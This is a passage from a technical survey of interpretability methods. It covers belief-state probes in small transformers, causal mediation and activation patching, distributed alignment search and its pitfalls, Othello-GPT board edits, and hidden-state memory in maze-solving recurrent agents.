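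In the comments on the online post of the same title, a reader raised a different objection. In Mess3, the belief is an invertible linear function of the next-symbol probabilities. With the parameters above, the probability that the next symbol is j equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (the belief in state j). A network that predicts the next symbol well must already contain this information, so the fractal isn't evidence of anything beyond one-step prediction.

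#### Beliefs that next-symbol predictions do not separate

A second process avoids this objection. It repeatedly emits two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who starts without knowing where the process is in this cycle can reach any of 36 belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next digit. For example, if the observer knows that the first random digit has just appeared, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first one was. But the first digit affects the prediction after that. If the second digit is 1, the third will be 1 only if the first was 0.

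Shai and colleagues could not recover these beliefs accurately from any single layer, but they could by combining the activations from all four. The distances between recovered beliefs closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-digit probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31).

The figure is high partly because the researchers fitted the regression to reproduce the beliefs. But the regression could not have succeeded if the activations had contained only next-digit probabilities, because these are identical for many of the 36 states. One-step accuracy right after the first random digit can't show whether a network has recorded that digit, because the network should predict 0 and 1 with equal probability either way.

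None of this shows that the transformer uses these representations, since it can also reread the earlier digits. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They say they had not tested whether their own networks perform belief updates, and in the online discussion they replied that they had not yet tried changing the representation to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

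### Follow-ups and a rival explanation

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer produces the Mess3 fractal. In exact belief updating, each new belief depends on the last, but attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier positions, processes the whole history in parallel. They found that attention starts from the long-run probabilities and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. The corrections shrink by the same factor with each step back, as their theory predicted. This produces a different fractal from the one the true beliefs form, and the next part of the layer bends it into approximately the right shape.

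A sum of separate corrections is a linear function of the raw history, so a linear probe on the symbols alone could compute it. Belief probes may instead succeed because the beliefs are easy to approximate from recent symbols, even without a trained network.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested this with two-layer transformers and a process with four hidden states and six symbols. In three versions of the process, the symbols revealed the state clearly, moderately well or barely. All 15 transformers came within 0.02 nats of the best possible log loss in validation. Linear probes then recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777, which looks impressive until one sees the controls. The table gives the probes' average error as a KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

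| How well symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Belief probes scored hardly better on the trained networks than on the untrained ones, and a probe on the last four symbols beat both. This is strong evidence against treating a high belief-probe score as a sign of learning, at least when recent symbols carry most of the information. The evidence applies less directly to the process with 36 beliefs, where a linear probe on the raw digits doesn't provide the necessary comparison.

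Abdullah X also sorted the activations into four groups, one for each hidden state, and swapped activations between runs. In the clearest version, a swap from a different group changed the prediction by 0.236 on average, compared with 0.009 for a swap within the group. In the hardest version, the changes were only 0.003 and 0.001. The label on the activations suggests that they came from the last layer, which would weaken the apparent evidence that the groups affect behaviour. Only the final readout would follow that layer, so the swap would replace one run's prediction with another's. The experiment would then show that the groups separate histories with different predictions, but not that the network computes with belief states.

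Other recent work extends these findings but does not settle whether networks use these beliefs. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained a transformer on five independent hidden processes whose outputs were combined into single symbols. Representing the beliefs jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with about 100 before training. This is good evidence that training changed how the network organises information. However, each belief again corresponded to exactly one set of next-step probabilities, so the result adds no evidence of structure beyond one-step prediction. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that hidden states also track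 the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to different tasks, most closely in later layers.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for similar structures in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. No one knows this model's true belief states, so he looked for groups of features whose activity formed a triangle or tetrahedron. He found 13 candidates and compared them with three groups of randomly chosen features that passed the same screening. If a group encodes a belief, the position of its activity within the shape should predict the next word better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one version of this test, and none of the random groups did.

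He then pushed the model's activations towards one corner of a shape and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. The eight candidates he tested scored between 0.118 and 0.419, while the random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358. Four of the five candidates that passed the prediction test did not qualify for this test because their descriptions weren't reliable enough. The fifth, which seems to represent grammatical person, had the highest score. But its predictive advantage held only near the corners, not for mixtures, which distinguish a belief from a simple category.

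### Decodable information and the model's output

Sometimes a probe finds the right answer in the hidden state when the model gives the wrong one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studies this with prompts that pair several names with tasks, add distracting text, and then ask for one name's task. In one experiment on the fully trained Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, a probe found the correct task in 95% of the trials the model got wrong. Choosing at random among the six tasks in the prompt would be right 17% of the time.

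A probe of the hidden state can recover answers the model gets wrong even when no information is lost between the hidden state and the output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the hidden state R equal Z. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1. It picks the answer with the higher score, so it always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe of the hidden state gives the correct answer in all of these cases. But the score for answer 1 also reveals Z exactly, so the scores keep all the information about Z that the hidden state has. The errors come only from picking the higher score.

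In general, if S is the list of scores and Ẑ is the model's answer,

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ),

where H is the uncertainty about Z that remains. Comparing a probe with the model's answer compares the two ends of this chain. To find out whether the final readout loses information, researchers have to compare a decoder of the hidden state with a decoder of the scores.

Ravulapalli and Chadha did this on prompts with new wording. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the log losses of the two decoders differed by only 0.007 (95% interval −0.179 to 0.162). This is weak evidence that the scores retain everything, because neither decoder worked well. The hidden-state decoder was 14% accurate and the score decoder 18%, close to the 17% expected from guessing among the six tasks. Each decoder had only about 20 training examples per possible answer.

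The researchers also pushed activations towards the answer the probe had decoded. Late in training, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. At an earlier checkpoint, pushing towards the decoded answer corrected only 56 of 298 errors, but pushing towards the true answer corrected 239. The earlier network already responded to a push towards the true answer, so the later improvement may mean only that the probe had become more accurate. Neither result shows that the model normally uses the direction of the push.

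In *Refit the Probe* (2026), deleting the direction that a probe had found reduced accuracy more than deleting any of 200 control directions did. But the deletion did not erase the information the probe had decoded, so the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model needs it.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's hardest cases were those where the prompt did not state the answer. When six models followed a variable through Python programs, a probe often recovered the variable's value on trials that the models got wrong, but it never scored higher overall than the models themselves. In another task, a text lists the contents of several boxes and then describes changes to them. Probes decoded the original contents with an accuracy between 0.54 and 0.87, but the updated contents with at most 0.29. The probes mostly recovered copies of information already written in the observed history.

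## How is causal mediation by a latent state tested?

A probe can find the even/odd bit in a network that never uses it. To learn whether the network's predictions depend on the bit, researchers have to change it while the network runs and check whether the predictions change as expected.

The theory behind this test comes largely from medical statistics. Suppose a drug acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is a mediator, a variable through which part of the drug's effect passes. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined the part that passes through a mediator and the part that doesn't, in a way that works even when the two interact. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) traces the definitions to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland and says Pearl renamed the effects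 they had defined.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

For a learned model, the history is the cause, the proposed latent state is the mediator, and the action or prediction is the outcome. Let h₀ be an original history and h₁ a changed one, which normally produce the latent states z₀ and z₁. Let Y(h, z) be the model's output when it receives history h while a researcher holds the latent state at z. Then

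total effect = Y(h₁, z₁) − Y(h₀, z₀)

natural direct effect = Y(h₁, z₀) − Y(h₀, z₀)

natural indirect effect = Y(h₀, z₁) − Y(h₀, z₀).

Researchers measure the direct effect by changing the history while holding the latent state at its original value. They measure the indirect effect by keeping the original history and setting the latent state to the value it would have had after the changed history. They usually average both effects over many pairs of histories.

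In the two-condition process, let h₀ be 01 and h₁ be 011, and let the output be the probability that the next digit is 1. After 01 the process is in B and a 1 is certain. After 011 it is in A and the probability is 0.3. Every perfect predictor therefore has a total effect of −0.7, but the other two effects depend on how it makes the prediction:

| What the network uses | Indirect effect (through the bit) | Direct effect | Total effect |
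|---|---|---|---|
| The even/odd bit | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| A fresh count of the digits | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| The average of the two | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.7 |
| Both, with a certain 1 if either indicates B | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |

In the last row, changing only the bit or only the digits has no effect, because the other still indicates B. If the change runs from 011 to 01 instead, either one alone is enough, and all three effects are +0.7. Pearl proves the general relation:

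total effect (h₀ to h₁) = indirect effect (h₀ to h₁) − direct effect (h₁ to h₀).

For the last row, this gives −0.7 = 0 − 0.7. In linear models, the direct and indirect effects of the same change add up to the total effect. They may not in neural networks, which are nonlinear, so researchers should test each pair of histories in both directions.

These effects are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* notes that the assumptions needed to estimate them may be too restrictive for many health studies. Researchers can avoid this problem with a neural network by running it on both histories, saving the activations from each, and running it again with any mixture of the two sets.

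In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made what they call a first attempt to interpret language models through mediation analysis. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". For this prompt the ratio was 0.14, and replacing "nurse" with "man" raised it to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the activation it has when the word is "man".

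In GPT-2 Small, the indirect effects of single neurons added up to only 4.0, while replacing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce each other, but the choice of scale may explain much of the difference. If a hundred neurons each raised the ratio by 5%, their separate effects would add up to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 131. Either way, neurons with small individual effects can have a large effect together.

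### Where to isolate the latent state

When Vig and colleagues replaced every neuron at the changed word, the indirect effect equalled the total effect by definition, because nothing of the original word remained. The same happens when the entire hidden state of a recurrent network is replaced, because everything the past contributes to the next step passes through that state. Even if a network only stored the raw digits and recounted them at every step, replacing its hidden state after 01 with its hidden state after 011 would lower the probability of a 1 from 1 to 0.3. The test therefore has to change a specific part of the hidden state, such as the even/odd bit, and leave the rest as the original history made it.

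A researcher also has to know everything the state includes. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, studied recurrent networks that predict the motion of two objects. One was an LSTM, which carries two sets of numbers from step to step, here 192 in each. Only the first set feeds the current output, but the network needs both to continue correctly. Replacing only the first would still let the past affect later predictions through the second.

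A transformer has more routes. Each layer can attend to earlier positions, so if a researcher changes the latent state at the last position, later layers can still read the original digits elsewhere. Replacing the activations at every position in a layer closes those routes, but the indirect effect then equals the total effect by definition, as in a recurrent network. It is usually more informative to change the proposed state wherever it occurs and measure how much influence still travels by other routes. (Strict mediation closes them by design, but few models work that way.)

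Pearl also defined path-specific effects, which measure the effect of a change that travels only along chosen connections while every other connection carries its original value. In a transformer, a researcher could give one later layer the changed bit while the others receive the original one. These effects are often impossible to estimate from medical data, but a researcher with access to a network's activations can compute them directly.

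Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied language models that reason through six hidden states before answering, without writing out the steps. They set one state to zero, let the model continue, and measured how much its answer probabilities changed at each later step. Much of the influence skipped intermediate steps, often going from an early step to the last, whereas in models that wrote out their reasoning, a change mostly affected the next step. Replacing one intermediate hidden state would therefore leave much of the influence of earlier states in place.

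### The parity conflict test

The most informative experiment on the two-condition process puts the even/odd bit, also called the parity bit, in conflict with the rest of the history and checks which one the prediction follows. It uses an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, which replaces part of the activations in one run (the base) with the same part from another run (the source). The procedure has eight steps.

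1. State the hypothesis precisely. Here it is that the network stores whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd, and predicts the next digit from that bit.

2. Choose a candidate subspace, the part of the activations that should hold the bit. In the simplest case this is one direction, given by a unit vector v, which a probe or the alignment method described below can supply.

3. Pair histories that differ in condition but are otherwise as similar as possible. The histories 00111 and 01111 have the same length and the same last three digits, but the first ends in B and the second in A.

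4. Replace only the component along v. If a_base and a_source are the activations in the two runs, the patched activations are a_base + (v · a_source − v · a_base)v.

5. Write down the predicted result before running the test. If 00111 is the base, the probability of a 1 should fall from 1 to 0.3. With 01111 as the base, it should rise from 0.3 to 1.

6. Repeat the patch between histories in the same condition, such as 00011 and 01111, which both end in A. The prediction should not change.

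7. Patch random directions too, with changes of the same length. Two runs usually differ less along a random direction than along one chosen to separate them, so an unscaled random patch would be too weak a control.

8. Test pairs that played no part in choosing v, including runs of 1s longer than any used to find it.

If the patched prediction is 0.3, the bit determined it, and if it is still 1, the remaining history did. A value of 0.65 would suggest that the network uses both. The reverse patch, which replaces everything except the component along v, measures the direct effect and should leave the prediction at 1 if the network relies only on the bit.

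The even/odd bit and the correct next-digit probability determine each other in this process, so the immediate prediction can't show whether the patch changed the bit or only a number that the network uses for its next output. To distinguish the two in a recurrent network, a researcher can leave the patch in place and feed in more digits. After 00111 with the bit changed to "even", another 1 should make the bit "odd", so the network should predict a 1 with certainty. Without the patch, the probability of a 1 would be 0.3. The patched and unpatched runs should continue to make opposite predictions until a 0 resets both. If the network recounts the raw digits at each step, the effect will disappear after the first prediction.

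Chen and Liu show why this follow-up should look at behaviour as well as the original direction. In earlier work, they adjusted a network's 192-number hidden state within a four-dimensional subspace, which changed an object's velocity in the network's predictions and redirected the next 12 steps. In the new study, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the change, measured by squared length, remained in that subspace after one step. They then calculated where the network's dynamics would carry the four original directions, and the resulting subspace contained 86.9% to 97.4% of the change. A researcher who checked only the original subspace could wrongly conclude that the network had discarded the change.

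A researcher can adapt the same test to private state. For the generator that picks its digits one step early, the researcher would take two runs with identical histories but different stored digits, and swap those digits. Each run should then emit the digit first stored in the other. In all other comparisons, both runs should use the same random draws, or chance differences will look like effects of the patch.

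### Causal abstraction and learned alignment

Causal abstraction generalises the parity conflict test from one variable to whole algorithms. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to part of the network, and makes corresponding changes to the variables and their matching parts. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the algorithm and the network still give the same outputs after these changes. For the two-condition process, the algorithm has one internal variable, which is "even" or "odd".

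*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching outputs alone do not show where the network represents a variable. Constructive abstraction is stricter, assigning each variable a separate block of the network's activations. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that interchange interventions test a restricted form of constructive abstraction. They use only values that the network produces on some input, so they do not show how it would respond to other values.

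The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of patched runs in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm as a faithful explanation of the network, under the interventions tested, if it scores 100%. Lower scores are harder to interpret. In the two-condition process, two histories drawn at random over a long run end in the same condition with probability (10/13)² + (3/13)², or about 0.645. On those pairs the algorithm's top prediction doesn't change, so a patch that did nothing would score 64.5%. Researchers should report the score separately for pairs that end in different conditions, where such a patch would score zero.

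Early studies patched individual neurons, which works only if each neuron holds one variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions that may involve many neurons. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) contrasts the two approaches. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes how DAS freezes the network's weights and uses gradient descent to learn a set of perpendicular directions, so that patching along them reproduces the hypothesized algorithm's output. Wu and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS showed that the network followed a simple two-stage algorithm exactly, but this was visible only in combinations of neurons.

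DAS chooses directions that produce the expected behaviour when patched, so its success on the pairs it was trained on is weak evidence that the network already used those directions.

### When patching misses a real effect

A network may store several copies of the same information, so patching one may do nothing. In the last row of the table above, neither the bit nor the count has any effect on its own when the change runs from B to A. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions a related problem that McGrath and colleagues found in language models, where some normally inactive parts take over when a researcher disables another part. Testing both directions and patching suspected copies together can reveal effects that single patches miss.

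Patching can also put the network into a state that no history would produce. If the network stores both the digits and the even/odd bit, they always agree in ordinary runs, so a patch that makes them conflict creates such a state. The network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Pairing similar histories reduces this risk because the patch makes smaller changes. Testing a precise prediction also helps, since a network damaged by the patch is unlikely to give a probability of exactly 0.3 after one patch and 1 after the opposite one. Researchers can also measure how far the patched activations are from those in ordinary runs.

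Making the patch smaller only partly solves the problem, because a researcher still has to test the full change even if small changes have the expected effect. Chen and Liu found that a linear approximation accurately ranked the effects of changes one tenth the size of their patch. But using an approximation based on the unpatched state to predict the effect of the full patch produced substantial errors.

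### When patching creates its own effect

A patch can also change behaviour through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero in ordinary runs, so the output then comes entirely from the third.

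Suppose a researcher patches along the direction that combines the first two units equally, with an input of 5 in the source and 1 in the base. The only difference along this direction comes from the disconnected first unit, but the patch spreads it over both units and so activates the dormant second one. The hidden units change from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the source input, although the third unit hasn't changed.

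Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then name John again as the giver of something and stop just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Earlier work by Wang and colleagues had found that the model passes along a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. DAS found a direction that seemed to carry this signal in the residual stream, and another in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. (An MLP layer processes each position separately.)

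The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What was patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing the part of the direction that could not influence the output eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference for the correct name. In the residual stream, all three patches worked, although the readable part was approximated there using three attention heads known to use the signal.

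The test used different names, objects and sentence patterns from those DAS was trained on, so memorised examples don't explain the result. After the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, there was a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that a successful patch does not depend on anything the layer has learned.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" for these cases. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a faithful direction can include a part that those components ignore. In the copying network, they removed that part from the obviously correct direction, that of the third unit. Patching from 5 into 1 then gave an output of only 1.8, which made the correct direction look illusory.

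That result depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than unit length. Rescaling it to unit length, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. But the same is true of the misleading combination of the first two units. Because the copying network has only one output, every direction has the same readable part once rescaled, so this control can't distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer can make either direction look like the real one. Their GPT-2 results are more convincing because they compare parts of the model that have separate roles.

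Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with an accuracy of about 85% in one of their own studies. They interpret the low rate as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components normally share the signal, so a component that reduces the preference by about half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Both could be right, since a patch can affect the output without revealing a variable the model normally uses.

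#### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a similar failure in which the patch connects two unrelated concepts. Its example is a hypothetical English language model with one added neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. A separate direction in the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Patching along a direction halfway between the two can make the subject's gender appear to control the verb, so that "the woman" leads to "are". In ordinary runs, the added neuron has no effect on the model's behavior, and gender does not affect the verb.

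The direction that controls the verb is active in normal use, unlike the dormant unit in the copying network. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS, using only linear maps, found such false connections in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

The parity conflict test has the same weakness. Suppose a network predicts by counting the raw digits but also contains an even/odd bit that it never uses. DAS could find a direction that combines the bit's direction with another that changes the next-digit probability. Patching along the combined direction would still change the prediction as expected.

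Patching the two parts separately would expose the problem, because the unused bit has no effect on its own and the other part should have none when the two runs have the same value for it. In real networks the parts are hard to separate, so researchers need other evidence. Makelov and colleagues compared their residual-stream direction with the direction to which the attention heads using the signal were most sensitive, and found a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions (identical directions have a similarity of 1). They recommend patching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where earlier components can't easily bypass the patch. For the even/odd bit, a useful check is to choose the direction using only the next prediction and then test whether later predictions alternate correctly, since a patch that affects only the next output should fail this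 test.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally uses linear maps, but a network might represent a variable nonlinearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops the linear restriction and allows any reversible map between the hidden state and a set of new coordinates. A researcher applies the map, swaps the coordinate assigned to a variable, and reverses the map to obtain a new hidden state.

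They prove that for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some such map aligns the two, under four further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, every layer must give each input a different hidden state, every output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must have enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's variables.

In the two-condition process, for example, the hidden state identifies the whole history, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute whether the count of 1s is even or odd and store the answer in one coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map can output a hidden state that produces the required prediction. The network then passes the test because the map does this computation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes the map in its proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

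Its experiments show that researchers can learn such maps in practice. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that could not do the task. In another experiment, on a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear maps were almost perfect in every layer, so they did not show where the network represented the variable.

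The flexible maps did not fit one algorithm for the comparison task, which copies the first input into an internal variable. It scored only about 50% with every type of map, and further tests suggested that even the non-linear map was too small for it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs.

Linear maps distinguished trained from untrained networks better. In the largest language model tested, with 410 million weights, these maps were nearly perfectly accurate only after training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This supports restricting the map, although *Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also mislead. Researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex. For the two-condition process, they can also fit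 the map on runs of up to ten 1s and test it on runs of thirty-one, where a map that has memorised the shorter histories will probably fail.

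## What have interventions found in game-playing and control agents?

Games and simulated tasks suit interventions because the software records the true state at every step. Researchers can use these records to train a probe, edit the activations towards a different state, and work out how the model's behaviour should change. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

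### Othello-GPT

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves determines the board, but working out who owns a square can require replaying much of the game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%. A table of full game histories would not contain the missing games, so storing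 whole games cannot explain the result. A table that matches only part of the history might still cover some of them.

The candidate latent state is the board. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same probe on an untrained network. Linear probes misclassified at least 20%.

To test whether the model's internal representation of the board affected its predictions, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified that square as a different colour. They then compared the model's N highest-ranked moves with the N legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error, so one wrong move counts as two errors. Across 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, or about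 one wrong move in 17 cases. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

This is strong evidence that the edited activations affect the predictions much as a board would. The main comparison was with no edit rather than a random edit of the same size, but a random edit is unlikely to produce the exact legal moves of one particular board. Li and colleagues also fitted the probe to read the board, not to produce chosen moves, so the result is less open to Makelov and colleagues' objection that a search for effective patches can find a dormant pathway.

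Editing a single layer was often not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of the disc at C4 at one layer, and the next layer restored it. Later layers can still read unedited activations at earlier positions. The best results came from repeating the edit at five successive layers, after which the change persisted. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that several layers gradually build the board while also using it. One layer may therefore be enough to read the board, but controlling it can require edits at several.

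#### A linear code for the board

The linear probes failed because of how the researchers had labelled the discs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent). Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly in the same model, compared with 75% under the old labels. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. A linear probe can't combine two facts this way, because doing so is equivalent to computing whether two binary digits differ.

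Guessing each square's most common state at each point in the game would be right 61.8% of the time. This is a better baseline than the probe on an untrained network, which scored 34% to 37%. Calling every square empty would score higher than that, so the researchers probably fitted the probe poorly.

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could make edits by addition alone. They turned an opponent's disc into one of the current player's by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction at every layer. The average error fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with gradient descent. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the error from 2.73 to 0.02. This method partly addresses the concern that a flexible map can do the computation itself, because adding a fixed vector does little computation.

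*MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the edits in transformers trained on more than one version of the rules. Directions that a probe had learned for ordinary Othello could control the model's board in a variant about as well as the variant's own directions did. The two sets were only moderately similar, so similarity between directions does not reliably predict whether they have the same effect.

#### The local-rules objection

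The edits do not show how the model works out the board. It could use many local rules instead of one general procedure. For example, a rule might be that if a player takes A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. Such a rule is sometimes wrong, and other rules have to correct it.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) describe evidence for this account, including a neuron that fires after a capture and updates the captured discs in the model's board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) extended the search. According to Cao and colleagues, that paper describes each neuron's activity with a decision tree based on the board and finds that neurons for the capturing rule are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

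Local rules are a natural solution for a transformer. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take one layer per move, up to 60, and this model has eight. The objection also doesn't undermine the causal result, because a board representation built from local rules can still control the next move.

How a network sets its state matters more for unfamiliar histories. In the two-condition process, a network could set its even/odd bit with separate rules for 01, 011, 0111 and so on, up to ten 1s. Patching the bit would change its predictions exactly as it would in a network that counts, but the rules would fail on a run of thirty-one 1s.

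The model may also have ways to find legal moves without the full board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues could sometimes read all the legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often as the game went on. Late in a game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so simpler rules might be enough. But editing the model's representation of the board in 1,000 late positions still worked, with an average error of 0.11, so that representation still affected the predictions, perhaps alongside other routes.

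#### The position in 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended the probing results more than the causal ones. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. They call this considerably stronger evidence that the models learn the board, but recovering the layout doesn't show that the models use it.

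The training data matter too. Cao and colleagues report that when Vafa and colleagues tested a version trained on championship games, it treated the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. Cao and colleagues infer that a model can rely on memorised statistics even when its board can be decoded almost perfectly. The original probing results don't fully support that inference, because Li and colleagues' best probe misread 9.4% of squares in their championship model, or about six per board.

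Cao and colleagues also studied how the model trained on random games handles the rules. The probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game but reached only 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, capturing nothing, and moving out of turn. A detector built without labels, using how far the activations moved between turns, ranked a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen legal move 68% of the time, or about 75% with a better representation of the activations. It relied on the activations moving less from the violation onwards, which might only reflect an unfamiliar sequence. Cao and colleagues leave the causal test, pushing the activations towards a violation, to future work.

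### Memory of a maze

Othello-GPT has access to every earlier move, but a recurrent agent can use past observations only through its hidden state. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained such agents to find a goal in 10 × 10 mazes while seeing only the nine squares around them. Each agent attempted the same maze several times. Reaching the goal returned it to the start but did not reset its hidden state, so it could use information from earlier attempts.

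Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state went through nearly the same loop on each attempt. The researchers summarised each loop by its centre and each route by a map, then used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in the hidden state that best matched features of the routes. At least ten dimensions had correlations above 0.7. When they built random hidden states that produced exactly the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after about three dimensions, so matching actions alone could not explain the result.

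They then tested whether these dimensions carried what the agent had learned. They took the hidden state of an agent that had settled on a good route and injected it at the start of a new run, in four versions:

| Starting hidden state | Most common time to settle on a route |
|---|---|
| Empty | about 250 steps |
| Full injected state | about 50 steps |
| Only the dimensions that best matched behaviour, rest random | about 50 steps |
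| Those dimensions random, rest kept | about 250 steps |

The second row is mainly a check that the procedure works, because a recurrent network's hidden state contains everything the network carries forward. The last two rows are much more informative. They show that the dimensions linked to behaviour were enough to preserve the advantage, and that the remaining dimensions could not replace them.

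The peaks of four histograms in one type of maze are too little evidence for the paper's further claim that the other dimensions are causally irrelevant, since a similar peak can hide worse performance in some runs. The test also did not include injecting a state from a different maze. If the state contains a route, the agent should try to follow the route from that other maze, which would show more directly what the state represents.

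*POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) found that old, unusual observations can stay in a recurrent agent's memory and "poison" its later decisions. The experiments changed what the agents saw, not their hidden states, so they show that old observations have lasting effects but don't identify which activations carry them.

### Plans in Sokoban

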